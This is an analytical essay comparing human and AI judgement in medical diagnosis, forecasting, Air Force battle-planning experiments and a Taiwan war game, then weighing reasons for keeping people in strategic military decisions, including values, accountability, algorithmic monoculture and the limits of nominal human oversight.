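Gains have been smaller when doctors themselves combined the AI's opinion with their own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI first made separate diagnoses, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own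 first, compared with 75% when they used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the clinicians who worked with it could be due to chance.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

A second model is a poor substitute for a person if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

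Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, a second model will add less as models improve.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose the same ones too. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. In Zöller and colleagues' data, two models that were both wrong were more likely to have the same first-choice diagnosis than a model and a physician who were both wrong.

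None of this means that a person always adds more than a second model, since the person must also be accurate enough.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is a useful test because the answer doesn't exist yet when people and models make their predictions. Researchers can also average the predictions instead of having to choose one.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to average five forecasts from a pool of five models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. The best combination used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered its score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked third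 in accuracy, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models.

The researchers picked the winner from all 101 permitted combinations using the same questions on which they scored it, so luck may have raised its score. Still, the result suggests that a well-chosen machine can supply some of the diversity that people might otherwise provide. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

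The evidence is mixed on whether people still improve AI forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on a standard set of questions. The system was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, but its forecasts added useful information to that consensus. The traders therefore still had information the system lacked, although some of them may have used AI themselves.

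In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models predicted the success of new ventures before the results were known. Combining the best person with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Groups made up only of models also did worse than Gemini alone, so the problem was simple combination rather than human input in particular. Simple methods often give every forecaster equal weight, even though a weaker one may deserve only a small weight. The study also identified the best forecaster after the results were known, while someone making a real decision would have to guess who that was.

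### Plans from the Air Force's experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments comparing people and machines on battle planning, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In one of them, according to the Royal Australian Air Force, AI doubled the number of problems people could handle and tripled the number of solutions, with no loss of quality.

The Department of War reports that in the second experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Their accuracy was similar to people's. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* adds that the machines produced 30 times as many options as teams working without them.

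The third experiment dealt with whole courses of action. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results.

| | Time | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best machine | Under a minute | 97% |

The table exaggerates the difference by comparing the best machine with typical human performance. The machines accounted for risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and the routes. A force could carry out a plan that passes a check on these points, but the plan may still be bad if an enemy can easily defeat it.

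The number of plans also doesn't measure their variety. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and many of those could be minor variations on one idea or share the same fault. In one case in the second experiment, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Generating more plans with the same algorithm would have repeated the fault, but a person who noticed it could have removed it from all of them.

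Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in the third experiment, but that planning algorithms had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. An officer told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be the final decision-maker. But a person who spent ten seconds on each of 300 plans would need 50 minutes, far longer than the machine took to write them, and would probably miss most subtle errors. In practice, a program would have to shorten the list first, and the person would never see the plans it removed.

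### Experts and language models in a war game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models responded to the same crisis in a war game. A US carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players advise the president over two moves. The 214 human players, all with relevant academic, military, intelligence or government experience, formed 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including the players' discussion.

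Players could choose from 21 actions. For 16 of them, the difference between how often GPT-3.5 and people chose the action was not statistically significant. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 teams, the comparison could have missed small differences. On the first move, all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they simulated a discussion or gave the team's decision directly.

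Groups of teams with similar averages can use different strategies. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the teams impose sanctions and half launch a cyberattack. Teams in the first group might always do both or neither, while teams in the second use all four combinations. The second group would then have twice as many strategies.

In Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the clearest loss of variety was within the teams. Simulated players hardly argued, and the researchers describe the players' discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Making all the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect on what the teams did. Giving a model different characters to play had increased variety in short stories, so this simple remedy may work for only some tasks. All three models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

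We can't tell whether the experts' disagreements were useful, because the researchers designed the game to have no best choice. It can show that people and models behave differently, but not whose advice was better.

### Slow results and opponents who adapt

Chess and Go players learn the result of a game within hours, and a program can play millions of games. Each case in the diagnosis studies had a known answer, and the forecasting questions took a few months to resolve. A country that changes its alliances or its nuclear policy may wait decades for the result, and it never learns what the alternative would have led to.

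People can't learn when to overrule a machine unless they find out how their decisions turned out. Suppose an official's interventions are right 60% of the time. Distinguishing this from a coin toss, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 200 interventions with known outcomes, or two centuries at one major decision a year. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had not told participants the outcomes of their decisions. Teams seemed to do somewhat better when researchers did tell them. The pooled results may therefore underestimate what people can add after practice with feedback, but strategic planners seldom get such practice.

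Slow results also mean that nobody can score a strategic plan before choosing it, so a persuasive bad idea can displace a good one.

Military planning differs from diagnosis because an enemy, unlike a disease, can study the planner's habits and adapt. An enemy with a copy of the planning program can rehearse against it, as the attackers did with KataGo. A plan that is best on average may then be the worst one to use, because the enemy expects it.

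A program can make its plans unpredictable without human input. Suppose a planning program can send a convoy down either of two equally good roads, and the enemy can watch only one. If the program always picks the same road, an enemy with a copy of it will always catch the convoy. A coin toss halves the risk, and a person who favours one road does worse than the coin. But random choice doesn't help when all the plans share a weakness. Choosing at random among KataGo's top-rated moves would probably not have saved it from the ring attack, because its evaluations missed a danger that human amateurs recognised.

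## Reasons for keeping people in strategic decisions

People may notice weaknesses in a plan that a program misses, as amateurs did with the ring attack, or suggest plans the program would not have found. Both of these reasons for involving people depend on human input adding useful diversity. A society may also want people to decide what its plans should achieve and to answer for the results, and those reasons would hold even if human suggestions did no better than random ones.

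### Adding options

The case for human–machine teams in war draws on centaur chess. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) describes "centaur warfighting", then a central part of the Pentagon's strategy, as a way to combine the strengths of people and machines. He told the podcast Conversations on Strategy that as machines improve, we should think about people and machines together rather than machines alone. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* extends the idea from the battlefield to strategy, promising "faster, more accurate strategic decisions".

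The argument that people should stay in strategic decisions because they diversify the plans considered has three premises. The machine's search must miss some good plans. People must be able to find some of those plans more efficiently than more search, random variation or a second model would. And someone must recognise that the plans are good. Chess is weak support for this argument, since human-computer teams had lost their measured lead over engines alone by 2013.

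Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, expect an AI to direct several people instead of a person directing several robots. One reason to take this seriously, given in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, is that current AI is much better at the mental tasks of war than at the physical ones. If each partner does what it does best, the machine will plan and people will carry out the plans. Scharre's case for people as planners therefore needs evidence that people are still better than AI at some part of planning.

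### Shared blind spots

A person who adds nothing to one organisation's plans might still be useful if many organisations rely on the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a simple case in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own human evaluator, or using an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

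Their proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms adopt it, both are worse off than if they had kept their evaluators.

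An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Three applicants are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks them correctly unless fooled, and then ranks them in reverse. Each firm's human evaluator is fooled 20% of the time, independently of the other's, and the algorithm is fooled 12% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a person | Other firm uses the algorithm |
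|---|---|---|
| A person | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| The algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but if both adopt it, their average falls from 5.48 to 5.40. Both firms then miss the best applicant whenever the algorithm errs, which happens 12% of the time, while two human evaluators both err only 4% of the time.

The benefit comes from independence, so a second algorithm could also provide it. Two algorithms, each fooled 12% of the time independently, would give an average of 5.72. People protect better than a second model only if their mistakes overlap less with the first model's, by enough to make up for any difference in accuracy. Kim and colleagues' finding that language models often choose the same wrong answer makes this more plausible. But people also lose their independence if they all consult the same model before deciding.

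The average loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* calculates a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market. Its 2026 analysis finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but does not rule one out in other models. In the example above, the loss is 1.5%.

A low average failure rate is less reassuring in war, where failures that happen together can be much worse than the same number spread out. Suppose ten allied forces use the same planning model, and an enemy's trick has a 12% chance of fooling it and making all ten fail at once. If each force instead relied on human planners with an independent 20% chance of being fooled, more forces would fail on average, but the chance of all ten failing together would be about one in ten million.

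### Goals and values

A search needs a way to score plans, and searching more can't show whether the score measures the right thing. Suppose one plan would capture a port in three days with 400 deaths, and another would take ten days with 150. A better program might find a third plan, but the choice between speed and lives would still depend on what people value.

The argument depends on three assumptions: a plan's aims can conflict, no calculation alone can settle how much each aim matters, and the people affected have a right to a say. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham appealed to that right when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that public policies often have vague and conflicting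 goals, which is one reason to let officials use judgment in individual cases.

People can also restrain a government by refusing to take part. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Soldiers and officials can question or refuse orders. A state that replaced them with AI would lose this check, even if all its plans were better by its own measure.

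Tests of useful diversity don't bear on this argument, because they rely on a measure of quality chosen in advance, and here people are choosing the measure. A more serious difficulty is that people may adopt the program's priorities without noticing. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk. An official who sees a machine's plans before thinking about goals may be similarly affected.

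A model could learn people's values from surveys and past decisions, perhaps more accurately than one official could guess them. Someone would still have to decide whose values count and what to do when those values conflict.

### Authority and responsibility

Voters can't remove a program from office, and a court can't imprison it. If a decision to use force is legitimate only when someone with the proper authority makes it and can be held accountable for it, a person must hold that authority, whether or not their input improves the plan.

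Governments that endorse human control disagree about what it requires. The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would require military AI systems to leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets.

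The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president also told the military and security agencies that month to adopt AI faster.

In November 2026 the 128 states in a UN weapons convention could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the US preferred voluntary rules and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether to make it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", another phrase that, as Green points out, has no agreed definition.

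Burnham has called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, including the ability to tell when it is going wrong and step in. But the UK's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

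Apart from the proposed ban on nuclear launch decisions, these positions barely cover strategic planning. A commander could follow the rules by approving every strike, even if a program had produced and ranked all the options.

Human approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. Green argues that human oversight shifts responsibility to operators who have little control over how an algorithm works, and away from the leaders who adopt it and the companies that sell it. The argument from responsibility therefore applies at least as strongly to the people who choose the system, set its limits and decide how much time its operators get to check each plan.

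### When approval is only nominal

Evidence that people improve an AI's search would not show that they can oversee it, because suggesting a good move and spotting a bad one are different skills. Someone who contributes good ideas may still trust the AI when it is wrong.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Some policies restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can comply by having someone approve each result without checking it. Others leave the final decision to a person, who may rely on the algorithm too much or too little. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, so more people were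 held before trial.

A third group of policies calls for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. Some guidance warns that decisions should count as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Such guidance could make results worse. If a program is right in 97 of 100 cases, a reviewer who overrules it in ten of them must be wrong at least seven times.

Green also cites a more favorable study of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. Most of his evidence concerns officials who handle many individual cases, often with fairly simple algorithms. Strategic planners may have more time for each decision, although they get much less feedback. The evidence shows that adding a person doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that carefully designed review would fail in strategy. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop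 and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly warns that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security in military AI.

### Pressure to remove people

If people add cost and delay without improving decisions, competitors who leave them out will have an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and that states relying on people for defence could fall behind states that give AI more power. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that some military planners already worry about people slowing down decisions, but argues that automation may make failures rarer but far more serious.

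Under this pressure, an organisation whose people find better plans has a selfish reason to keep them. If people only supply values or take responsibility, much of the benefit goes to the public while the organisation bears the cost. Competition therefore gives organisations the least incentive to keep people for these two reasons, even though both would still hold if human input did not diversify plans. Organisations may also drop people who protect against shared blind spots, since each firm in the hiring example gained by switching to the common algorithm.

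The outcome isn't inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Rules requiring every competitor to keep human review would also reduce competitive pressure, because nobody could gain by dropping it. But states would need a way to detect cheating, and the UN convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a binding rule.

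### Where to put the person

The reasons for involving people support different roles, and each role has its own costs.

| Role | Reasons for it | Cost in speed | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | Values, authority | Low, unless goals change often | A bad goal distorts every plan |
| Proposing early alternatives | Added options, shared blind spots | Low if people work while the program searches | Weak ideas waste trials or displace better plans |
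| Choosing among machine plans | Values, authority | A delay for every decision | Wrongly overruling the program, or missing plans left off the list |
| Vetoing | Authority, values, shared blind spots | A delay for every decision that needs approval | Blocking good plans or approving bad ones |
| Reviewing afterwards | Authority | None before acting | Finding the mistake too late |

Setting objectives is the easiest human role to justify without evidence that people add useful diversity, and it takes much less time than checking every plan. According to one article in War on the Rocks, people will stay in command of missions without performing every task themselves. People would still need to revisit the objectives, since a program can score well on a goal while defeating its purpose.

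People who propose alternatives should do so before they see the machine's plans, or they may lose the independence that makes their ideas useful. Early human input also worked better in the etching game, though its players could test each recipe.

Choosing among finished plans lets people settle trade-offs that the score left open, but only if the plans make different trade-offs. A commander given three versions of the same fast attack on the port, each with heavy losses, would have no real choice.

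A veto can be worth having even if people usually use it wrongly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans have a serious flaw, and a reviewer stops 20 of those but also blocks 95 of the 950 sound plans. More than four in five vetoes are then mistakes. The veto still prevents more harm than it causes if carrying out a flawed plan is over five times as harmful as blocking a sound one, not counting the reviewer's time. This is a reason to reserve vetoes for decisions that could do great or irreversible harm, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and not to judge vetoes by accuracy alone.

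Review afterwards comes too late to prevent such harm. Green therefore proposes an additional review before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that any human oversight works, then win public approval. Military secrecy would make this difficult, though a legislature could examine classified evidence in private. Later reviewers also need to know what the program proposed and what people changed. The Senate committee's draft would require records of how weapons select targets and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses.
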